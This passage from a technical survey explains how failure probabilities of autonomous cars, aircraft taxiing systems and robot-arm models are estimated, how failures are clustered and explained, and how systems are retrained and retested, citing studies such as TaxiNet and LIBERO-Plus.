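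With two separate groups of failures, a single bell curve may settle on one. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested this on four simulated systems. They took the true probabilities from 10 million random runs, then gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average relative error and its spread over the repetitions, in per cent:

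| System | True probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum kept upright | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | +15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 pulling out of a dive | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +39 ± 88 | +63 ± 175 | +6 ± 10 |

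The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy proposal pushed it in only one direction, and the estimate came out at about half the true value. The repetitions agreed closely, so a tester who repeated the experiment to check it would have become more confident in the wrong number. Plain Monte Carlo estimates vary widely because 50,000 runs contain about one failure on average, but the tester can at least see from the spread that they are unreliable.

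The last column belongs to a method that chooses each disturbance according to the situation at that moment. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in situation s ends in failure, and let s′ be the situation that disturbance x leads to. The ideal proposal is

q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′)/v(s).

Suppose the driver ahead has a 1% chance of braking hard. The collision probability is 50% if the driver brakes hard and 0.1% otherwise, so v(s) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.6%. Hard braking accounts for most of this, so the ideal proposal has the driver brake hard in about 83% of runs. Each step has weight v(s)/v(s′), and the weights along a failing run multiply to the failure probability at the start because the other terms cancel.

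The quantity v is unknown. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, calculated it for pairs of cars on a grid of positions and speeds, working backwards from collisions, and used a neural network to combine the pairs into a five-car scene. With this method, the car under test crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 0.11% under plain Monte Carlo. They left a low-variance estimate of the failure probability to future work. To keep the problem manageable, they also let only one other driver deviate at each time step, so an estimate from this proposal would leave out collisions that require two drivers to deviate in the same step.

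Delecki and colleagues replace the grid with a trained network that takes in the current situation and returns a bell curve for the next disturbance. For the pendulum, the network learned to push in the direction the pendulum was leaning, and so found both kinds of fall. The average errors in the table are all 6% or less. However, the "true" values are also estimates, and the one for the pendulum is based on about 196 failures, which gives it an error of about 7%.

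Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, divides one rare event into a chain of less rare ones and needs no formula for the proposal. In the mist example, 10% of ranges are below 33.6 m. A tenth of those are below 28.4 m, a tenth of those below 24.5 m, and a tenth of those below 21.4 m. Finally, 72% of ranges below 21.4 m are also below 21 m. The probability of a range below 21 m is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.72 = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵.

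At each level, the tester keeps the runs below the threshold, copies them to restore the original number, and makes small random changes to the copies. The tester accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the runs in proportion to their real probability, and rejects any change that takes a run back above the threshold. If the runs at each level were independent, about 18,000 runs in total would give an error of 10%. In practice the tester needs more, because copies resemble their originals.

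Splitting handles many dimensions better than a bell curve does, but it depends on a score that falls as danger rises. For the car with two faults, the score r − 21 is highest where the second fault begins, so the first round would discard every run near 59 m.

### From two to a hundred thousand times faster

Importance sampling is hard to use on long simulations because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its disturbances. Suppose the mist scenario also contains 200 sensor-noise values that don't affect the outcome, and the proposal shifts each by a fifth of a standard deviation. These shifts multiply m by exp(200 × 0.2²), or about 3,000. The tester now needs 1.6 million runs, more than plain Monte Carlo would need.

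O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, an early attempt to estimate the accident probability of a whole driving system. They trained networks to imitate drivers recorded on a California highway and placed the car under test among five of them. The disturbance model covered the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 numbers that determine how the other drivers behave. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. To keep the weights under control, the researchers let the cross-entropy method shift the average of each of the 404 numbers by at most 0.01. The method learned to box in the car under test and speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%, and dangerous runs became 2 to 20 times as frequent.

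At the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs of a driver based on lidar (a laser scanner) gave a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ when sampled from the learned proposal and 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ with plain Monte Carlo. But learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the method saves runs here only if the tester can reuse the proposal.

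For a camera-based driver, training took only 20,000 runs, and the estimate took another 50,000. This estimate was lower than the plain Monte Carlo estimate at all four thresholds. At one threshold it was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ for plain Monte Carlo, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. That difference may be chance, but missing a group of failures would also lower the estimate.

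Five years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported cutting the testing needed by a factor of a thousand to a hundred thousand. The surrounding cars drive like the human drivers in recorded data, except that a network occasionally makes one of them perform a dangerous manoeuvre. Steps in which every car drives naturally have a weight of 1, so only a few steps affect the product of the weights. The network learns only from moments when a crash could soon follow. In a preliminary task with the same training method, this removed 99.3% of time steps from the training data.

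On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million 400-metre drives in natural traffic and in 0.32% of drives in learned adversarial traffic. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives with plain Monte Carlo sampling and an average of 91,000 with the adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles that its software treated as real.

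In one of their variants, the network learned from drives that its own current strategy had produced. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate for natural traffic came out too low. The researchers avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed strategy.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continued this line of work by adapting the traffic to the vehicle under test. In the review *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry practitioners reported that they already use some of these methods, such as subset simulation, and named the large number of dimensions as a key limitation.

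### A failure rate for a runway detector

With only a few conditions, a tester can estimate the failure probability from a surrogate model. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results and choose three new tests in each round:

1. The first goes where the model is most uncertain, with a preference for likely conditions.
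2. The second goes to the predicted boundary between success and failure, starting with its likelier parts.
3. The third is a random draw from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how likely the conditions are.

After the last round, the method evaluates the surrogate at 250,000 grid points and adds up the probabilities of the points where it predicts a failure, without running the real system again.

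Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. They generated the images in a flight simulator, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. Approach angles followed a normal distribution with mean 3° and standard deviation 0.5°, and short distances were more likely than long ones. A test failed if the network missed the runway. Because the method is designed to find failures, 571 of the 999 tests failed. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so plain Monte Carlo would have produced about 6 failures in the same number of tests.

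Nobody knows the true failure probability for this network, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from artificial problems. On one with a similar failure region, the method's error was 0.7% after 999 tests. The same surrogate had an error of 51% when the tests came from a Sobol sequence. On another problem, with two separate failure regions and only 90 tests, exploration provided most of the protection against missing a region. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4%, close to the 3.6% from all three rules together, while choosing tests only at the boundary gave an error of 94%.

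The 0.58% figure is for single images. It is not the share of landings that would go wrong, because an aircraft takes many images during each approach. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches, which they would prefer to learn from flight data. A grid as fine as theirs would be impossible with ten conditions. They report that the work supplements the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

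### How exposure changes the answer

The distribution of approaches in that study is an assumed operational profile, and small errors in such a profile can matter more than large errors in the tests. Suppose that a car spends 2% of its encounters in fog, where it fails once in a thousand, and that it otherwise fails once in a million. The overall failure probability is

0.02 × 10⁻³ + 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵,

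and fog causes 95% of the failures. If the true share of fog is 4%, the total almost doubles. If the failure rate outside fog is twice the assumed one, the total rises by only 5%. An operator who keeps the car off the road in fog reduces the total to 10⁻⁶, about a twentieth, without changing the car.

A tester can also use the profile to decide how many runs to make in each condition. Drawing encounters from it at random takes about 4.8 million runs to reach an error of 10%. The tester can reach the same error with 590,000 runs by making 230,000 in fog and 360,000 outside it, then weighting the two results by 2% and 98%. If the car moves to a foggier region, the tester can keep both results and change only the weights, provided that the fog there is similar.

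### When no run fails

Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random truck runs produced no collision. The estimate k/n is then zero, which is obviously too optimistic, but the runs still limit how large P can be. If the failure probability is P, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for P gives

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The 95% upper confidence bound on the truck's collision probability is 0.15% per simulated cut-in, or about one collision in 670 cut-ins. If the true probability were any higher, the chance of seeing no collisions in this series of tests would have been less than 5%.

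The bound can be far above the true failure probability. The invented car in light mist would probably also complete 2,000 random runs without a collision, and the tester would then report the same 0.15% bound, about 21 times the true probability. Lowering the bound to the true probability, 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, would take about 41,000 runs without a failure, and the car has only a 5% chance of completing that many without one.

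The calculation is simple, but its conditions are easy to break:

- **The runs must follow the operational profile.** If 2% of the 2,000 runs are in fog, only about 40 test the car there, and the bound for fog alone is 7.2%. The 0.15% no longer holds in a place with much more fog.
- **The runs must be independent.** If they are slight variations on 100 recorded encounters, they may tell the tester little more than 100 runs would, and the bound for 100 runs is 3%.
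- **The test software must recognise every failure.** If it misses half of them, the bound doubles.
- **The tester must keep every result.** Someone who sees a collision, decides that the scenario was unrealistic and deletes it no longer has a clean series.
- **The system must stay the same throughout.**

For the truck, the profile is one scenario with one assumed noise distribution, so the 0.15% applies to that simulation. Whether it also holds on a highway depends on how realistic the simulator is.

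### Searches that find nothing

A search that tries to cause a collision and finds none in 2,000 runs gives no bound on the failure probability, whereas 2,000 random runs without a failure do. The derivation of the bound requires the chance that a run fails when the system has failure probability P. This chance is P in random sampling, but in an adaptive search it depends on where the search started, how it chose the next test and where the failures lie, and it can be zero even when P is large. If the invented car fails whenever the sun is low, which is 10% of the time, a search that stays in the fog can miss this failure in all 2,000 runs, while 2,000 random runs would include about 200 with a low sun.

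The search settings also matter. In the truck study, changing only the learning rate made collisions rare. A search that finds no failure is therefore evidence about the search and the system together. It is more persuasive if the same search has found known faults in similar systems. Such a record is a reason for confidence, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the system will fail.

The tester can get an upper bound on the failure probability by drawing some of the runs at random from the disturbance model. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of being such a draw and otherwise comes from a fixed proposal. If the system's failure probability is P, each run fails with probability at least P/10, so n runs without a failure give an upper bound of 30/n on P. This is ten times weaker than the bound from plain Monte Carlo, because only the random tenth of the runs can be relied on to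 reach every kind of failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* develops guarantees for importance-sampling estimates with a limited number of runs. Each guarantee specifies an accuracy and a level of confidence that the random draws achieve it.

### Miles on the road and earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) applies the zero-failure calculation to road tests. US road crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths,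 or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. O'Kelly and colleagues use this argument to justify simulation.

The numbers are so large because deaths are so rare. Feng and colleagues put the rate of crashes of any kind for average US drivers at 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a system matches it. A developer could therefore demonstrate a low crash rate quickly and infer a low death rate from it, but only by assuming that the same share of crashes is fatal as with human drivers. That assumption would be wrong for a system that avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian when driving fast.

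The calculation also leaves out evidence from before the first mile, such as component tests and simulation results. Bayesian inference can include this evidence, but it normally requires a prior, which is a full probability distribution for P, and nobody can justify the prior's exact shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor describes the prior only partially, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits that description.

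Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure, before the test, that P is at most ε = 0.01%, and wants to be sure that P is at most b = 0.15%. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits exactly at ε and the other 10% just above b, because this is where bad systems are hardest to tell from good ones. After n runs without a failure, the probability that P is at most b is then at least

0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / (0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ).

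With n = 2,000, this probability is 99.3%, and 533 runs are enough for 95%. An assessor who started only 50% sure would need about 2,100 runs to reach 95%, slightly more than the plain calculation requires. Unlike the confidence bound, the result is a probability that the system is good enough, but it is only as sound as the initial 90%. If the 90% came from the same 2,000 runs, the assessor would be counting them twice.

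### What an update does to earlier evidence

All these calculations assume the system doesn't change, but developers update driving software often. After an update, strictly speaking, n goes back to zero. If the hundred cars in the RAND example received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Even if no one died, the upper bound for each version would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per mile, about 150 times the human rate.

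In ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one function and keep the existing evidence for the rest. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so it is not enough to test only the conditions the update was meant to improve. Testing the underwater networks only in cloudy water would have missed their loss of accuracy in clear water.

An assessor can carry over some evidence from the old version by stating how likely it is that the update made the system no worse. Suppose the assessor was 99.3% sure that the old version met the 0.15% limit and is 95% sure that the new one is at least as good. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 0.7% + 5% = 5.7%, so the assessor can be at least 94.3% sure that the new version meets the limit. After ten such updates without new tests, this lower bound falls to 49.3%.

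A learned proposal can reduce the number of new runs needed. Feng and colleagues trained their adversarial traffic against one driving model and used it unchanged on a second. The estimate was still accurate and took about a thousandth of the usual number of runs. A proposal can also be reused after an update if the new version fails in roughly the same places as the old one. If the update has introduced a fault somewhere else, the old proposal may almost never test it, and the estimate will again be too low, with a small reported error. A tester who reuses a proposal therefore also needs separate plain random runs on the new version. If n of these runs don't reveal a fault, it could still occur in up to 3/n of runs.

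## What do the failures have in common, and can they be repaired?

A search that finds 300 collisions shows that a system can crash, but not what to change. All 300 may come from one fault, or 290 may come from one fault and ten from another that is far more likely on real roads. Engineers who examine the collisions one by one could study the first fault hundreds of times before they reach the second. To diagnose the system, they have to sort the failures into failure modes, which are groups that arise in the same way, then find what causes each mode and which part of the system is responsible.

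Few researchers have studied how to debug autonomous driving systems. For *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) searched for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025. They screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 results and kept 15, two of which catalogue past bugs without proposing a method. They divide debugging into four tasks: simplifying the failing scenario, locating the fault, explaining how it led to the failure, and repairing it. Their study covers only modular systems, which they consider easier to explain and more relevant to industry. Many existing techniques need access to a system's internal modules.

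### Sorting failures into modes

K-means is a common clustering algorithm. The tester chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres among the failing runs. It assigns each run to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its runs, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the invented car fails in thick fog and in clear air with a low sun, the algorithm should put the two kinds of failure in separate groups, provided the tester rescales the conditions so that visibility in metres doesn't dominate the distances between runs. But the algorithm returns as many groups as the tester chose, however many causes there are.

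When hundreds of numbers describe each run, testers often compress them first with principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the runs differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Suppose three failing runs have sensor errors of (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) at two time steps. Their average is (2, 4), and each run differs from it by a multiple of (1, 2). One component therefore explains all of the variance, and one number per run is enough to reconstruct both errors.

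Warner and colleagues applied this analysis to 300 failing noise sequences that adaptive stress testing had produced for the commercial truck planner, and found three groups by clustering. The errors across the road followed a similar pattern in all the failures, while those along the road varied more. The first three components explained only 40% of the variance, so the failures have less in common than three groups might suggest. The researchers then converted the groups back into typical noise sequences, which they call eigenfailures. Replaying these caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so much of the other noise in the original runs was probably not needed to cause a collision.

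The researchers also conclude that errors along the road affect the outcome more than errors across it, but the analysis doesn't establish this. An error that varies widely among failing runs may make no difference. The noise model also makes errors along the road about nine times as large as those across it for a vehicle 50 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side. Replaying the failures with the errors along the road set to zero would test the conclusion directly.

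The eigenfailures most clearly revealed a weakness in the search. A collision requires errors to the left, but the solver first adds needless errors to the right. Engineers can't use the groups to identify a flaw in the truck's perception system, because the simulation supplied the other vehicle's true position plus artificial noise. The groups do give them some error patterns that the planner can't handle. How useful these patterns are depends on the accuracy of the noise model, and Warner and colleagues did not compare the simulation with real driving.

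### Rules that separate failures from successes

Looking only at failing runs can be misleading. If 90% of all tests and 80% of failures happen on dry roads, the failure rate is 2.25 times as high on wet roads as on dry ones, but the failures alone make dry roads look more dangerous. Rule learning avoids this mistake by comparing failures with successes.

A decision tree does so by splitting the runs repeatedly, each time on the condition and threshold that best separate failures from the other runs. Suppose the invented car fails in 30 of 100 runs. The tree first splits at 17 m/s, and 27 of the failures are among the 40 faster runs. It then splits those 40 runs at a detection range of 35 m, and 25 of the 26 runs below that range fail. The resulting rule is "faster than 17 m/s and a range below 35 m". Its precision, the share of matching runs that fail, is 25/26, or 96%. Its recall, the share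 of all failures that it covers, is 25/30, or 83%.

The anchors method instead starts from one run and looks for a small set of that run's conditions that almost guarantees the same outcome when the other conditions vary. The resulting rules are often precise but may cover few cases.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, used both methods on a network that detects cars. They wrote four scenarios in Scenic, generated 950 training images for each in a video game, and learned rules from conditions such as time of day, weather, distance and car colour. They then added each failure rule to its Scenic program as a constraint and generated 500 new images. The best rules gave these results:

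| Scenario | Failures without the rule | Failures with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car intruding on a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hiding another | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Cars merging, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% |

On the traffic island, the detector tended to fail when the car was a particular model within 8.84 m of the camera, and it did well when the car was more than about 11 m away. Few engineers would have guessed this, because a closer car looks larger.

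The new images are a fairer test than the ones used to derive the rules, and some rules did badly on them. For the last scenario, one of the four variants of the method produced a rule with a failure rate of 9.9%, slightly below the rate with no rule. The best rule for that scenario specifies the models of three cars and a range of colours for each. With 14 equally likely models, only one image in 2,744 would contain that combination of models, and fewer still would also match the colours. Kim and colleagues report that the failure rules had very low recall on their test images, in some cases zero. These rules are useful for generating more failures, but they don't explain most failures.

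A rule can also include only conditions that someone recorded. The game sometimes added pedestrians that the Scenic program hadn't specified, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why the anchors method did poorly in the scenario with the hidden car.

### Testing a causal guess

A condition can predict failure without causing it. Suppose the invented car has met 1,000 pedestrians, some of them carrying umbrellas:

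| Weather | Umbrella | Encounters | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Rain | no | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Dry | yes | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Dry | no | 760 | 19 | 2.5% |

The car fails in 8.5% of encounters with an umbrella and in 2.9% of those without, so a rule learner given only the umbrella data would attribute failures to umbrellas. But within each kind of weather, the umbrella makes no difference to the failure rate. Setting rain and umbrellas independently at random removes this misleading correlation. An adaptive search can reintroduce it, because if the first collision it finds happens to involve both rain and an umbrella, it will try many variations that keep both.

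The tester can check a guess about what caused a failure by replaying the run with only one factor changed. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who is carrying an umbrella in the rain. If the car still hits the pedestrian without the umbrella but stops in time without the rain, the rain was a cause. One replay of each version isn't enough when identical runs can end differently, because a car that fails half the time has an even chance of passing the next run even if the change has no effect. Five failures before the change and five successes after it are much stronger evidence, since for that car a change with no effect would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result.

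*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates such replays for self-driving cars. In one example, LAV, an open-source driving system, stops without warning in a roundabout. When the scene is replayed without a red truck ahead, the car drives on, so the truck triggered the stop. The tool searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents an accident, preferring objects close to the car and in front of it. The traffic must also behave much as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, the tool could prevent any collision by stopping all the other vehicles.

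Shaw and colleagues point out that removing a vehicle can have side effects. One car may delay another, so a replay without the first car also changes when the second reaches the system under test. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object in turn from a simulated scene and measures how the driving changes. It uses these changes as a causal reference for judging attention, a quantity inside some networks that researchers often read as a sign of which inputs matter to the network's output.

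Varying one condition at a time can also miss a failure that needs two. The invented car stops in time at 14 m/s in clear air. It still stops in time if the tester only adds fog or only raises the speed to 20 m/s, but it collides if the tester does both. Removing either the fog or the extra speed prevents the collision, so each is necessary for this failure, and only the two together are sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) searches for both kinds of explanation with budgets of 100 to 400 simulation runs, and uses a third of the budget for necessary conditions when it looks for a similar run that avoids the failure.

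### A taxiing aircraft and its shadow

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) is an early study that covered the whole cycle from finding failures to repairing them. It tested TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. Like the taxiing system that Akinwande and colleagues studied, TaxiNet has a neural network that uses wing-camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a handwritten controller that steers. Boeing supplied a version of the network without describing its training images, so the testers in Berkeley didn't know which conditions the training had left out.

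They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates tests from Scenic programs, runs them in a simulator and records the results. The program varied six conditions: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course. It had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of over 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

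With so many failures, the difficulty was explaining them. Fremont and colleagues plotted performance against each condition and found three patterns:

- The system consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light.
- It veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along it. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and the simulated images showed that the crossing hid the markings.
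- Clouds made performance worse at 8 a.m. but better at 2 p.m.

The last pattern was puzzling, because the runway is bright and clear on a cloudless afternoon. The researchers compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with the simulator's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the large swings in afternoon performance disappeared. A plot of clouds against performance could not have shown that the shadow was the cause, because clouds also change the brightness of the whole scene.

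In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a taxiing system with a wing camera. Its success rate was high from about 9 a.m., the time of its training images, until 1 p.m., and then fell sharply as the wing's shadow reached the runway. They attribute the drop to the shadow but don't describe a run without it, so their evidence for the cause is weaker.

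NASA's SYSAI tool lets a tester vary faults in the system's own parts as well as other conditions. It also builds a surrogate model to predict where safe behaviour ends, and places many of its tests near that boundary. In one experiment, SYSAI varied the camera's brightness and contrast while the aircraft started from the same place each time. Most of the failing runs ended with the aircraft off the left side of the runway, but one ended at the start because the simulated engine had run out of fuel. Clustering these failures by camera settings alone would have grouped that run with the camera faults.

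In another experiment, SYSAI placed a small black square on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square had little effect in most positions, but it sharply reduced performance near the horizon or the front wheel. A test of one random position would probably have suggested that the system copes well with a dirty lens.

### Which part is at fault?

To find which part of the system handles the shadow badly, Fremont and colleagues replaced TaxiNet's estimates with the true distance and heading from the simulator and repeated the failing runs. Every run now met the requirement, so they attributed all the failures to the network. The controller may still have contributed. It steers well with perfect estimates, but a controller that tolerated brief errors might have met the requirement despite some of the network's mistakes.

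The test works on TaxiNet because a tester can replace an estimate with the true value, which an end-to-end network gives no opportunity to do.

For modular cars, Feng and colleagues compare the messages between modules in the accident with those in the replay that avoided it. They look for the module whose messages differ first, then change only that module's settings. This narrows the search a lot, since Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has over 1,100 settings. In the roundabout example, LAV brakes when a network's estimate of the probability that braking is needed exceeds 0.1, and the red truck produced an estimate of about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, while raising the car's speed limit did not.

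That makes the threshold one cause of the stop, but a higher threshold may be a poor repair. The network would still partly mistake red trucks for red lights, and the car would now ignore a real red light that scored 0.4. More generally, Shaw and colleagues explain that different faults can produce the same failure. A car that doesn't stop may have failed to see the obstacle, or its controller may have failed to send the braking command. Shaw and colleagues found no tool that automatically traces a driving failure to the responsible lines of code. Such a tool would be of limited help with a learned component, whose behaviour depends more on its parameters than on any line of code.

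Replays also require a simulation of the incident. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) proposes a method for autonomous heavy vehicles that needs only the recording, so it can be used when nobody can reconstruct the scene. It produces a ranking of possible causes, which engineers still have to check.

### Retraining, and searching again

Fremont and colleagues repaired TaxiNet by training new networks on images from their Scenic program, which covered times from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and weather from clear to stormy. They kept the training set the same size. They also tried adding 20% more images to the first new set and training that network further:

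| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more images near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus 20% more of the same | 85% | – |
| Random set plus 20% from a search for failures | 82% | – |
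| Random set plus 20% from the crossing | 73% | – |

The networks trained on random or evenly spread conditions performed about equally well throughout the day and with every type of cloud. The difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference between two such rates, each from 4,000 runs, is about 0.9 percentage points. Fremont and colleagues consider a failure rate of 14% far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

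The last three rows show why more examples of a failure don't always repair it. Adding ordinary images raised the success rate by three points, adding images of failures didn't raise it, and adding images of the crossing lowered it by nine. Emphasising the crossing in a completely new training set worked better, but it cut the share of images from the parts of the runway without special emphasis from 60% to 15%, and the network did worse on those parts than the other retrained networks. At the crossing, the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the line.

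Retraining can also make a system pass the failed tests without removing the weakness. Suppose the invented car overlooks pedestrians in yellow raincoats, and a search finds 50 such failures, all on one street corner that it kept returning to. After engineers add the 50 images to the training data, the car passes all 50 tests. The network may have learned to recognise pedestrians in yellow raincoats, or only to expect a pedestrian on that corner. In the second case, the car still overlooks pedestrians in yellow raincoats elsewhere and may brake at the corner when nobody is there.

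Replaying the 50 tests can't distinguish these two outcomes, but new tests with raincoats on other streets can. Those tests still cover only the problem the engineers already know about. Shaw and colleagues warn that changing a network's parameters to correct one error can move the failure to another scenario, so the tester also needs to search the whole test space again, guided by the repaired system's results.

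Fremont and colleagues ran a search of this kind on the first retrained network, which met the requirement in 82% of runs. After around 1,200 runs, the cross-entropy method was placing 79% of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway and another 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 m. Retraining had removed the failures that depended on the time of day, but the crossing remained a problem. The random tests after retraining were also new, but they came from the same program as the training images and used the same runway and simulator. The results therefore don't show whether the network would handle the aircraft's shadow at another airport.

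When a failure begins well before the crash, the repair may need examples from earlier in the run. *CounterPlay* (2026) trains simulated drivers further on tasks they have failed, because many of the remaining failures recur when the drivers try again. It uses a second network, trained to predict how well the driver will do, and restarts from the latest saved moment at which that prediction was still high enough, trying several driving styles from there. A driver that brakes too late can then learn to brake earlier, whereas training only on the last half second would mostly show it collisions that no braking could prevent.

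## How are robots controlled by large pretrained models probed?

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", into movements of a robot, usually an arm with a gripper. Developers start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. Testers often use models such as the open-source OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5.

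Robots controlled by large pretrained models are harder to probe than a braking car, whose conditions are mostly numbers such as speed and visibility. The wording of an instruction and the look of a mug have no natural scale, so a tester can't bisect between "pick up the mug" and "grab the cup". Camera position and table layout matter too, and the possible tasks are endless because a user can type any sentence. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, identifies both this open-ended variability and compounding errors as threats to reliability. A small error can move the arm into a position unlike any in the model's training data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

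Success is also hard to judge. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so a program can check whether the bowl is on the plate, but someone has to write that check for each task. With a real robot, a person or another model has to judge the result. In an image, a peg that is all the way into its hole may differ by only a few pixels from one that isn't.

### One change at a time

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many models complete over 95% of its 40 standard tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten models on these tasks while changing one of seven factors at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the models. The last column shows the average loss over all ten, in percentage points.

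| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1 | 95.2 | 94.2 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 4.3 | 15.8 | 62 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 50.3 | 6.6 | 60 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7 | 25.3 | 79.4 | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 34.3 | 70.4 | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 59.1 | 79.6 | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 71.8 | 61.0 | 25 |
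| Background textures | 92.4 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 23 |

Each model's column is a performance profile. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are only 1.9 points apart on the unchanged benchmark, but which is the better choice depends on the operational profile. Suppose a workshop's camera stays fixed, but the arm starts half of its tasks from an unfamiliar pose. OpenVLA-OFT would succeed in (97.1 + 37.2)/2 = 67% of tasks and UniVLA in 73%. If instead the arm always starts from the same pose but the camera is knocked out of place before half of the tasks, OpenVLA-OFT would succeed in 78% and UniVLA in 50%.

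The ranking of the factors depends on how far the testers changed each one. Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest moved the camera to twice its original distance or swung it around the scene by up to 75°. The table still shows that different models have different weaknesses under the same changes.

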